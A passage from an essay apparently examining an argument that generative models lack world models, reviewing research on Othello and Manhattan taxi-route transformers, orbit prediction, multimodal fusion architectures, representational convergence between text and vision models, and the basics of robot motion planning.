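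Spiegel concludes that such a prediction reflects the training data better than it reflects the game. But a network can use heuristics and still represent the board. The B4 rule is about the state of a square, so the network could compute the board that the probes recover by combining many similar rules. The heuristics matter if they fail in situations that the training data did not cover, and a score on ordinary games may not reveal those failures.

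### A map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) shows how misleading a high rate of legal moves can be. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

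They therefore propose a test based on longer continuations. The test checks for compression, meaning that a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. It also checks for distinction, meaning that a model separates two sequences that lead to different states, since some continuation should be legal after one and illegal after the other.

To apply these tests, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes through a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on random walks through the city, and a third on slightly varied shortest routes, with results close to those of the first. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent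 of new trips.

The team then simulated detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The scores below range from 0 to 1.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

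The shortest-route model was almost useless once one turn in ten was changed. The random-walk model did far better, although it had learned nothing about efficient driving from its training data. It had seen many more combinations of place and destination, but its training set was also about 30 times larger, so variety alone may not explain the difference. The team saw a similar pattern with Othello, where the network trained on random games passed the new tests and played almost perfectly despite forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed.

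Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise fit. The resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes looked much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

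In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of that random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To test whether the model also represented the streets, they activated the representation of one intersection and supplied a legal turn. The representation of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets, and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. This tests how the state changes after an action, so it is closer to Spiegel's sense of a world model than a probe for the current position is.

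They attribute the bad routes to the model losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations. On long trips that are still far from their destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. These situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the positions in the reconstruction test. The model made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of the test rides. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely, which is good evidence for this explanation.

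Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model represented the correct shared intersection where the routes met. The failures came later, on difficult continuations.

This weakens the claim that next-turn prediction produced no map. The model can still get lost, because even a perfect map is not enough to navigate reliably without knowing one's location. The detailed analysis was of the random-walk model, and the shortest-route model collapsed much sooner.

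The training objective seems to matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares four objectives on the random-walk data. All four models scored 100 per cent on the next-turn test, but the one that also learned to predict its next internal state produced a map closer to the real one. Spiegel is right that next-token prediction puts little direct pressure on a network to form a coherent map, but a developer can add that pressure and still use a generative model.

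### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Taxi routes involve a map but no physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of each planet and its sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next position. On new systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation.

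They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and the sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The team fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions were poor, although that much data should have been enough if the network had organized its knowledge around Newton's laws.

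In a larger test, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and didn't depend on distance. A simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

That comparison somewhat favours the simple program. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet but the planet also needs more force to accelerate. Nobody could therefore work out the mass from the positions alone. The team partly compensated by including two force values from each test system in the training data. The solar-system test avoids most of the problem because the team rescaled the forces within each orbit, and the network did badly there too.

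The team also gave three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from each of five simulated systems. Each prompt included the force at ten points but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other points were poor. This test was small, and the models are now old. Poor estimates also may not mean that a model lacks Newton's law, since it may be able to state the law but fail to recognize that it applies to an unlabelled column of numbers.

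*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the design of the original network. The network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so it had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute $r$. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

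Even then, a network with access to 100 past positions did not settle on Newton's method. Probes showed that it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). It had learned to fit a curve to the past and extend it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. When the researchers restricted the network to the two most recent positions, it represented the forces with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short interval $\Delta t$,

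$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Without a long record to fit a curve to, the network has to work out the acceleration.

The experiment supports both sides of the argument. An ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces, so the architecture does not make the failure inevitable. But the researchers got that result by restricting the network in a way suggested by the physics they hoped to find. Their task was also easier, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass. And the curve-fitting network made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour it. Fitting an ellipse stops working when a spacecraft fires its engine, whereas a calculation of forces can include the thrust. A robot is like the spacecraft because its own actions keep changing what happens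 next.

Vafa and colleagues found a related bias in models trained on Othello, which tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, its mistakes often left the set of legal moves unchanged. This fits Spiegel's claim that next-token training keeps only what helps predict the next token. Even so, predicting moves taught their transformer a good deal about the board. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network that had not first learned to predict moves.

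### "The fridge is in the apple"

Spiegel has a separate argument about language itself. Linguists distinguish syntax, the rules for arranging words into sentences, from semantics, the literal meaning of the sentences. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical. A simple grammar would generate it with the rule

$$S \rightarrow NP\ \text{“is in”}\ NP,$$

which says that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, the words "is in" and another noun phrase. People reject the sentence because they know that fridges are larger than apples.

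Spiegel points out that a system with no knowledge of size could also reject a sentence that puts the fridge in the apple. It could give "the fridge" and "the apple" each its own grammatical category and replace the general rule with one that allows the apple in the fridge but not the reverse. This would need a special rule for every sensible combination, and he thinks a system could learn these rules from an enormous collection of text. He conjectures that language models work roughly this way, but with far more abstract rules.

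The example shows that correct sentences are weak evidence of understanding, but it does not show that networks use such rules. With 10,000 nouns, separate rules would have to cover about 100 million ordered pairs. Storing an approximate size for each noun takes only 10,000 numbers and is enough to classify most of those pairs. Since a network has a limited number of parameters, training may lead it to store sizes instead of separate rules. The sizes would also help it predict sentences about lifting, packing and doorways.

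Two tests could help show whether a network has a general representation of size or only rules about familiar pairs of nouns. A researcher could invent an object, mention once that it is as long as a bus, and then ask whether it fits in a lift. Rules about familiar pairs would not cover the new object, so the network would need a general representation of size to work out the answer. A stronger test would be to intervene on the network, as was done with Othello-GPT, by changing one internal quantity for "apple". If the answers about fridges, pockets and doorways all changed together, the network would be using something that works like size. If only the answer about fridges changed, Spiegel's account would be more plausible.

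Another test, called compression, checks whether a model draws the same conclusions from different descriptions of the same situation. Vafa and colleagues tried this with puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression score was 0.21 out of 1. Rules tied to particular wordings would produce this kind of inconsistency. The result is from 2024, however, and is weak evidence about models trained since then to reason at length.

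If a network passed any of these tests, Spiegel could call its representation of size one more abstract rule about symbols. But "syntax" would then cover everything a network might do with text, and no observation could count against his claim. To keep the claim testable, he would have to name something that a system with only syntax cannot do.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who took the Othello result as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. The paper accepts this if "understanding" means using a representation within a particular domain. But it argues that using an acquired representation does not show that a model can acquire a new one in some other way. This distinction resembles Spiegel's complaint that models inherit human concepts without learning to form their own.

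### What text leaves out

*Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, gives the best-known argument that text alone cannot teach meaning. They define "form" as the observable signs of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" as the relation between those signs and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no data from which to learn that relation.

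In Bender and Koller's example, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It has never seen the objects they write about, but it learns the patterns in their messages well enough to reply in place of one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot give useful advice because it does not know what the words refer to.

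The example is persuasive for an octopus that has read only small talk, but a language model has read about bears, sticks and improvised weapons, and can give sensible advice. This undermines Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour, though it does not refute their claim about meaning. Their argument is more convincing for details that people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a wet stick.

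Qihui Xu and colleagues looked for such gaps in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. Some ratings concerned qualities with little connection to the senses or movement, such as how emotional a word is. Others concerned how strongly people experience something through a particular sense, or through actions with a part of the body such as the hand. The models' ratings resembled people's most on the non-sensory qualities, less on the sensory ones and least on those related to movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on qualities related to vision.

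This pattern supports Spiegel's view that text is a poor source of knowledge about bodies. The benefit of images is less helpful to his argument, because it suggests that adding a modality can fill the corresponding gap, as the developers of multimodal systems hope. However, the models differed in other ways besides their visual training, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Rating how much a word involves the hands is also a different ability from controlling a robot that handles a cup, and a network could have either ability without the other.

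### What pen and paper cannot do

Premise 2, that many physical problems cannot be reduced to manipulating symbols, is meant to explain why these gaps matter. Spiegel's examples of tasks nobody can do with pen and paper include sweeping a floor and driving a car.

These examples conflate working out what to do with doing it. Nobody can heat a room with pen and paper either, but a digital thermostat controls the heating by comparing two numbers. In principle, a person could take the numbers from a robot's cameras and joints, carry out every step of its program by hand and write down the next motor command. The calculation would take far too long, and writing down the command wouldn't move the broom. But if the robot's motors received the same commands in time, they would move the broom exactly as they would if the robot ran the program itself.

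If "symbol manipulation" includes digital computation, premise 2 is false for driving, one of Spiegel's own examples. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, and digital computers turn their sensor readings into steering and braking commands. The taxis need sensors and wheels, but needing a body doesn't limit what a program can compute.

A weaker version of the premise, that ordinary language does not express everything needed to control a body, is much more plausible. "The broom is against the wall" leaves out the broom's exact angle and weight, the friction of the floor, and how these change from moment to moment. Someone could write the measurements as digits, but the result would be a sensor recording in text form, not something people would ordinarily write to each other. DeepMind used this approach for Gato, converting joint angles and motor commands into tokens.

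Spiegel needs only the weaker version to argue that a model trained on ordinary text will lack knowledge required for housework. To rule out multimodal systems, he would need the stronger version, that no computation on sensor numbers could do housework. He seems to reject that version at the end of the essay, where he says the hardest mathematical part of AGI is already solved because researchers have discovered universal function approximators. These are networks that can in principle approximate any function in a very broad class. He says researchers still have to decide which functions are needed and how to arrange them.

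His doubts about prediction still apply to robots, because the orbit network learned a method that did not carry over to forces even though it received numerical positions rather than sentences. The shortest-route taxi model is an even closer comparison, because developers often train robots on recordings of people completing a task successfully. Like efficient taxi routes, these recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

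## How networks for text, images and actions are joined

Premise 4 of Spiegel's argument is that joining networks for separate modalities does not produce coherent concepts. Whether that is true depends on how developers join them, and the methods differ. Some developers train an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar representations for a picture and its caption. Others attach a trained image encoder to a trained language model, or train one network on text and images from the start.

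### Matching images with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. During training, the encoders turn each image and each caption in a batch of $N$ captioned images into an embedding. CLIP measures the similarity of every image to every caption as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training makes the $N$ true pairs more similar than the mismatched ones, a method called contrastive learning.

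*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) gives the full loss. With $I_j$ for the embedding of image $j$ and $T_k$ for the embedding of caption $k$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}.$$

The left-hand sum treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the $N$ captions as options, and the right-hand sum treats each caption as a question with the $N$ images as options. The temperature $\tau$, which was 0.01 at the end of CLIP's training, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with another. At that temperature the two exponentials differ by a factor of $e^{5}\approx148$, so between those two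 options the correct caption gets a probability of more than 99 per cent.

CLIP's developers chose this method because it was efficient. They cited evidence that generative image models need over ten times as much computation to learn equally useful representations. CLIP can recognize a category without special training by comparing a photograph with captions such as "a photo of a zebra". It cannot write a caption or draw a picture, because it has no decoder.

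### Connecting an image encoder to a language model

A developer who wants answers about a picture can use a trained language model to write them. But the model takes token embeddings as input, and these differ in size and organization from the output of an image encoder. LLaVA, a VLM from 2023, connects the two with a small network called a projector. The image encoder divides the picture into small squares and produces an embedding for each. The projector converts these to the form of token embeddings, and the language model uses them and the question to predict the answer. LLaVA's developers first trained the projector alone, then trained it together with the language model on questions about pictures.

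DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) uses cross-attention instead. It adds new layers between the existing layers of a language model and leaves the old parameters unchanged. In the new layers, each text token can use information from the image embeddings, so the image doesn't have to be part of the token sequence.

The connection between an image encoder and a language model can be simple. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a single linear projection was enough for good results on captioning and questions about images. A linear projection only computes weighted sums, so it can't do much interpretation, and the image encoder must already have organized pictures in a way that the language model could use.

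*A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses the term late fusion for networks that combine modalities only after an encoder has processed the image. It distinguishes late fusion from delegated perception, in which a language model calls a separate tool that describes the image in words. With delegated perception, the language model doesn't receive anything the description leaves out.

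### Training one network from the start

In early fusion, text and images enter the same network with almost no separate processing. Meta's Chameleon (2024) converts each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192. A transformer then predicts the next token, whether it represents text or part of a picture. This directly extends how language models are trained, but it loses visual detail because each part of the picture has to match one of the 8,192 available tokens.

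Meta's Transfusion, also from 2024, avoids the rounding. It predicts the next token for text and uses diffusion for images, which means learning to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models of this type from scratch at Meta and New York University. If $z_0$ is the clean image in numerical form and $\epsilon$ is random noise, training mixes them as

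$$z_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,z_0,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network sees the mixture and learns to predict $z_0-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the image. To draw a picture, it starts from noise and follows its own predictions in 25 steps. One set of training runs minimizes both errors at once, with the image error weighted three times as heavily as the text error.

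ByteDance's BAGEL (2025) also generates both text and images, but it starts from a pre-trained language model and uses one encoder for understanding images and another for generating them. Google describes Gemini as multimodal from the start, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it had trained GPT-4o as a single network for text, images and sound. Neither Google nor OpenAI publishes enough detail for outsiders to check which parts were first trained separately.

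### Which systems are patchworks

LLaVA and Flamingo fit Spiegel's description of a patchwork exactly, because each joins an image encoder to a separately trained language model. BAGEL also started from separately trained parts, although its developers trained it further on mixed data. CLIP does not fit, because its two encoders learn together, but its image encoder became a common part of other patchworks. Chameleon and Transfusion mostly do not fit either, though each still relies on a separately trained component to convert pictures into tokens or compact numbers.

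Even the pre-trained image encoder may be optional. Tong and colleagues normally used one whose parameters stayed fixed. When they gave the network raw pixels instead, it produced worse pictures, but its accuracy on questions about images fell only a little.

Spiegel's description still fits most systems in use. In the white paper *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, August 2026), the computer vision researcher Deva Ramanan describes most multimodal models as "really single-modal models" that gain their other modalities later, through adaptors. He attributes this to practical reasons and names pre-training on raw signals from several senses as a neglected direction. A laboratory that has paid for a good language model has an obvious motive to reuse it, so the prevalence of patchworks reflects cost more than what generative models can do.

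In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on mixtures of text and images to compare late fusion, which keeps a separate image encoder, with early fusion, which does not. Using the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for text, they found that the loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.0492}$ for early fusion and $C^{-0.0494}$ for late fusion, where $C$ is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent with either design. However, the best late-fusion model for a given amount of computation was larger. With ten times the computation, its ideal number of parameters grows about 4.3 times, compared with 3.4 times for early fusion.

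A separate image encoder therefore did little harm, which is evidence against the idea that any division between modalities seriously harms a model. But Shukor and colleagues trained every part together from scratch, so they did not test a model joined from separately trained parts. Their models also produced only text and had at most 4 billion active parameters.

### One image with many captions

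Spiegel objects that contrastive training misrepresents how modalities relate, because one image fits many captions. Geometry shows what he is worried about. Suppose the embedding of a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with "a dog in a park" and also with "a border collie leaping for a red frisbee". Each caption is then about 25.8 degrees from the image. The captions are furthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of it, at 51.7 degrees from each other, so their similarity must be at least

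$$2(0.9)^2-1=0.62.$$

If both captions had a similarity of 0.99 with the image, they would have a similarity of at least 0.96 with each other. If both had a similarity of exactly 1 with the image, their embeddings would be identical, and the information that only one of them mentions a frisbee would be lost. Pulling both captions towards the image therefore makes their embeddings more alike. The same would happen to the many different movements that carry out the instruction "clear the table".

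The calculation overstates the problem for CLIP itself. CLIP's loss falls as true pairs become more similar than false pairs, and at a temperature of 0.01 a difference of 0.05 is plenty. Matching images and captions in CLIP typically have a similarity of around 0.3. At that value the formula gives a minimum of −0.82, which hardly restricts the captions.

More seriously, the loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong. If two captions suit a photograph equally well and have the same similarity to it, the one labelled correct can get a probability of at most one half. The loss for that image then stays at $\log 2\approx0.69$ or above, even though the model has made no mistake. Training can lower it only by exploiting some difference between the captions, which may be a useful detail or just a habit of one of the writers.

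None of this applies to a model that generates captions, which assigns a probability to each possible caption given the image. If half of people would mention the frisbee, the best prediction is 50 per cent for each version. The remaining loss reflects variety in what people write, like the term $E$ in the scaling formula. The embeddings of the two captions can be as far apart as necessary, because the training loss doesn't pull them towards the image's embedding. A diffusion decoder can likewise produce many pictures for one caption by starting from different noise.

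Spiegel accepts that newer designs have dropped the strict requirement. But the old problem can return through the image encoder, which many VLMs take from CLIP or one of its successors. In 2024 Shengbang Tong, who later led the work on "Beyond Language Modeling", found with several co-authors that CLIP embeds some visibly different photographs almost identically. VLMs built on CLIP often failed simple questions about the differences. A language model cannot recover a detail that the encoder discarded, however well it handles variety in captions.

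### Whether meaning lies in the decoders

Spiegel next objects that a shared embedding leaves out much of a concept, so the decoders have to supply the details. In his view, meaning lies in how a decoder processes the embedding. He argues that if each decoder has its own training objective, the text and image versions of a concept may not match.

The point about decoders applies to any network, including one that had learned everything through a body, because a list of numbers has meaning only through what the rest of the system does with it. The risk of inconsistency is more specific, and a researcher could test it, for example by asking a system to draw a mug with its handle on the left and then asking the same system which side the handle is on. Frequent disagreement between the drawing and the answer would support Spiegel.

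Tong and colleagues found some indirect evidence against him in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model had 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selected 16 of them for each token. The model used largely the same experts to describe pictures as to draw them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. One would not expect this if the two tasks relied on separate visual concepts. But sharing parameters does not guarantee consistent answers, so the mug test would still be worth doing.

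Another of their comparisons is more favorable to Spiegel's argument. A design with one encoder for understanding images and another for generating them, as in BAGEL, did worse than a single shared encoder, both at predicting text and at drawing what a prompt described. Splitting vision between two encoders does seem to hurt performance, and the remedy here was a better choice of encoder.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

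Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that separately trained networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks, whatever modality they learn from. One reason they give is that few representations work well for many tasks, so learning more tasks narrows the range of representations a network can end up with. If they are right, scaling would gradually remove the inconsistency that Spiegel expects, even before anyone joins the networks.

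Their main test uses 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision model selects the ten most similar pictures, and a language model that has never seen an image selects the ten most similar captions. The score for item $i$ is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s_i=\frac{|\mathcal N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap\mathcal N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{10}.$$

The average would be 1 if the models agreed perfectly and about 0.01 if they agreed only by chance. Huh and colleagues found that language models with lower prediction error agreed more with vision models.

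*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that this involved little agreement. One typical pair of models scored 0.135, sharing between one and two neighbours out of ten. The score fell to 0.008 when the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures instead of 1,024. Pairs of models for the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

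The reason is that a small collection may contain only one other car, so both models choose it. Among millions of pictures, the vision model may choose a car seen from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption that names the same make. When Koepke and colleagues widened the neighbourhood to 1 per cent of the collection, the agreement between text and images stayed stable as the collection grew. The models form similar broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap.

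Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer came with closer agreement with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to poor captions. The correlation between a language model's exam score and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after the team shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Performance on mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

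Herbst and colleagues' comparison with CLIP is harder to reconcile with Spiegel's argument. The best pairs of separately trained vision and text models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, whose encoders were trained specifically to match images with text. Models of the same modality reached about 0.5. But they again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so they haven't answered the objection about fine detail.

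Other critics make a similar distinction. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the scores for effects of network size. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Plato to Aristotle*, agreement about neighbours still grows with model size after that correction, but the growth in a broader measure of similarity largely disappears. They add that the hypothesis claims something close to full agreement, whereas overlap between neighbours is a weak standard.

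Spiegel probably overstates the inconsistency of broad concepts such as "dog" and "car", but his case is stronger for details. To grasp a cup, a robot has to detect which way the handle points, and text and vision models diverge on details of this kind. Some divergence is useful. If image embeddings contained only what captions contain, adding a camera would give a language model nothing new. Huh and colleagues note that touch conveys shape but not colour, which may prevent complete convergence. A joined system has to translate between its modalities, but it can do so without making their representations identical.

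### Separate streams for text, images and actions

Spiegel also doubts that an agent's experience should be divided into text, images and actions. A person uses the same eyes to read a road sign and to see the road, but most models receive written text and images in different forms.

Mixture-of-experts models offer a partial test, because the router can learn which experts should process which tokens. Tong and colleagues gave their router no rule about modality and trained it to spread the work evenly. Most experts still specialized in text and some in images, while later layers had more experts that handled both. Shukor and colleagues also saw specialization, and found that a learned router performed better than one that assigned tokens by a fixed rule based on modality. Some division between text and images therefore seems useful, but designers shouldn't fix it in advance. This is close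 to what Spiegel recommends.

The test is not entirely fair to him, because text and image tokens reached the network in different forms, which let the router separate them from the start. The router might have divided the tokens differently if all the text had been supplied as images.

A completely unified network has its own problems, and *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) lists several. The network may rely on one dominant modality and ignore the others, signals from different modalities may interfere with each other, and one modality may start to overfit while another is still improving. These problems would also affect the single perception system that Spiegel prefers. Liang treats the choice between unified and modular designs as an open scientific question.

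The separation between actions and text or images is less fixed than he suggests. Many developers attach a separate action component to a vision-language model, but Tong and colleagues didn't need one because they wrote navigation commands as ordinary text.

### Counting letters and reading text as pixels

Spiegel says that VLMs cannot count the letters in a word partly because they cannot see what they are writing, and he gives this as a symptom of the divided streams. The usual explanation is tokenization. One of OpenAI's tokenizers splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the network receives a number for each fragment. Those numbers don't show that the first fragment contains one "r" and the last contains two, so the network has to learn the spelling of each fragment from other evidence in its training text.

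In both explanations, the letters are missing from the input, but the remedies differ. The model needs images of text if the problem is a lack of sight, whereas smaller tokens should help even a model without vision if the problem is tokenization. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024) supports the tokenization account. It processes text as bytes, the basic units of computer storage, and without any images it scored about twice as high as a comparable token-based model on a set of tasks involving individual characters.

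Models that reason at length can count the letters in a word more simply, by first writing it out letter by letter, which usually puts each letter in its own token. A model with a programming tool can run a short program instead. Models still made mistakes when they answered immediately, and when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, users reported that it counted three b's in "blueberry". Letter counting is still a fair example of information lost at the input, but it is poor evidence of a permanent limit on multimodal models.

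Spiegel's broader idea, that a model should process writing the same way it processes other images, has had some success. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust and colleagues, 2022) describes PIXEL, which converts text to images and learns by filling in missing patches. PIXEL did much better than BERT, a text model, on scripts that neither had seen in training, and it handled deliberate misspellings better, but it did slightly worse on text in the Latin alphabet. CLIPPO, a Google model from the same year, uses one encoder for both photographs and images of captions. It nearly matched CLIP-style models at classifying and retrieving images, with half the parameters.

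Reading text as pixels can even save computation. DeepSeek-OCR (2025) turns a page into image embeddings and reconstructs the text from them. It recovered about 97 per cent of the text correctly with up to ten text tokens per image embedding, but accuracy fell to about 60 per cent at twenty tokens per embedding. All this shows that the separate text stream is a choice, as Spiegel says, and that a developer can remove the separation within a generative or contrastive model without giving it a body. DeepSeek-OCR itself joins an image encoder to a language model, so a patchwork can also read text as pixels.

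### Whether one modality helps another

If the parts of a multimodal model shared no concepts, training it on images should not improve its handling of text, or vice versa. In *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, the blogger alexiglad says that such cross-modal transfer has "not been observed at all", and that teaching a language model to process images often makes it worse at reasoning about text. He blames the data, because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. "A dog playing in a park", for example, omits the breed, the pose and the light. He expects better results from video and sound, which are aligned in time without labels.

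Experiments since 2025 contradict the claim that there is no transfer, most clearly for transfer from text to images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models that were each trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data, plus between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. More text improved results in every category of visual understanding tested. It also lowered the error on generating images without a text prompt, so the benefit didn't come only from understanding prompts better.

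Tong and colleagues tested whether general data could replace examples of the task. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. They trained others on 20 billion tokens of those questions and 80 billion tokens of either text, captioned images or video. All of these models did better than the first, although they saw only a fifth as many examples of the task.

Training on one kind of data can also help with another when the examples are not paired. *Better Together* (2025) describes an audio classifier that improved when its network also trained on unrelated images and text. It also reports that an image classifier did better starting from BERT's parameters than from random values. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) reports that an intermediate training stage can adapt a language model's parameters to visual tasks. Some of what a network learns from text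 is evidently useful for images, which is hard to explain if it learns only rules about words.

Images help much less with text. Tong and colleagues found that adding video left text prediction about the same or slightly better, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. They suspect that the captions' unusual style caused the decline, not the images. A difference in training may partly reconcile their results with alexiglad's complaint. He was writing about existing language models that are later trained on images and may lose some of what they had learned, whereas Tong and colleagues trained on text and visual data from the start.

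*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compares models that received the same 250 billion tokens of text, with or without up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Average scores on 16 text tests barely changed, but the models that had also trained on images did better on questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words. Their advantage grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. These models had more training data in total, so the comparison does not show that images help more than the same amount of extra text would, but it does suggest that a network can use something it learned from pictures when no picture is present. Finding a route through a maze described in words is much easier than moving a robot arm around a crowded kitchen shelf, where several joints move at once and any part of the arm can hit something.

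## What motion planning requires

A robot arm reaching into a crowded shelf has to move its elbow and forearm, as well as its hand, without hitting anything. Motion planners describe the position of the whole arm as one list of numbers, then search for a series of these lists that takes the arm to its goal without a collision. The mathematics for this is much older than generative models. An instruction such as "put the cup away" leaves much of the movement unspecified.

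### Configurations and paths

A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. An arm with seven joints usually has seven. A configuration $q$ gives a value, such as a joint angle, for each degree of freedom, which fixes the position of every part of the robot. Configuration space is the set of all configurations, so a single point in it represents the position of the whole arm, whatever the arm's size.

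*Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem for a robot with $d$ degrees of freedom and a configuration space $Q\subset\mathbb{R}^d$. A function $F(q)$ equals 1 if the configuration is allowed and 0 if some part of the robot hits something. Given a starting configuration $q_0$ and a set of acceptable final configurations $Q_*$, the planner has to find a continuous path $\tau:[0,1]\to Q$ such that

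$$\tau(0)=q_0,\qquad \tau(1)\in Q_*,\qquad F(\tau(\lambda))=1\ \text{ for every }\lambda\in[0,1].$$

The last condition makes the path collision-free. It applies at every moment of the movement, so a good final position is not enough.

Forward kinematics calculates the hand's position from the joint angles. Inverse kinematics calculates joint angles that would put the hand in a desired position. The forward calculation always has one answer, but the inverse one can have none, several or infinitely many.

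### An arm with two joints

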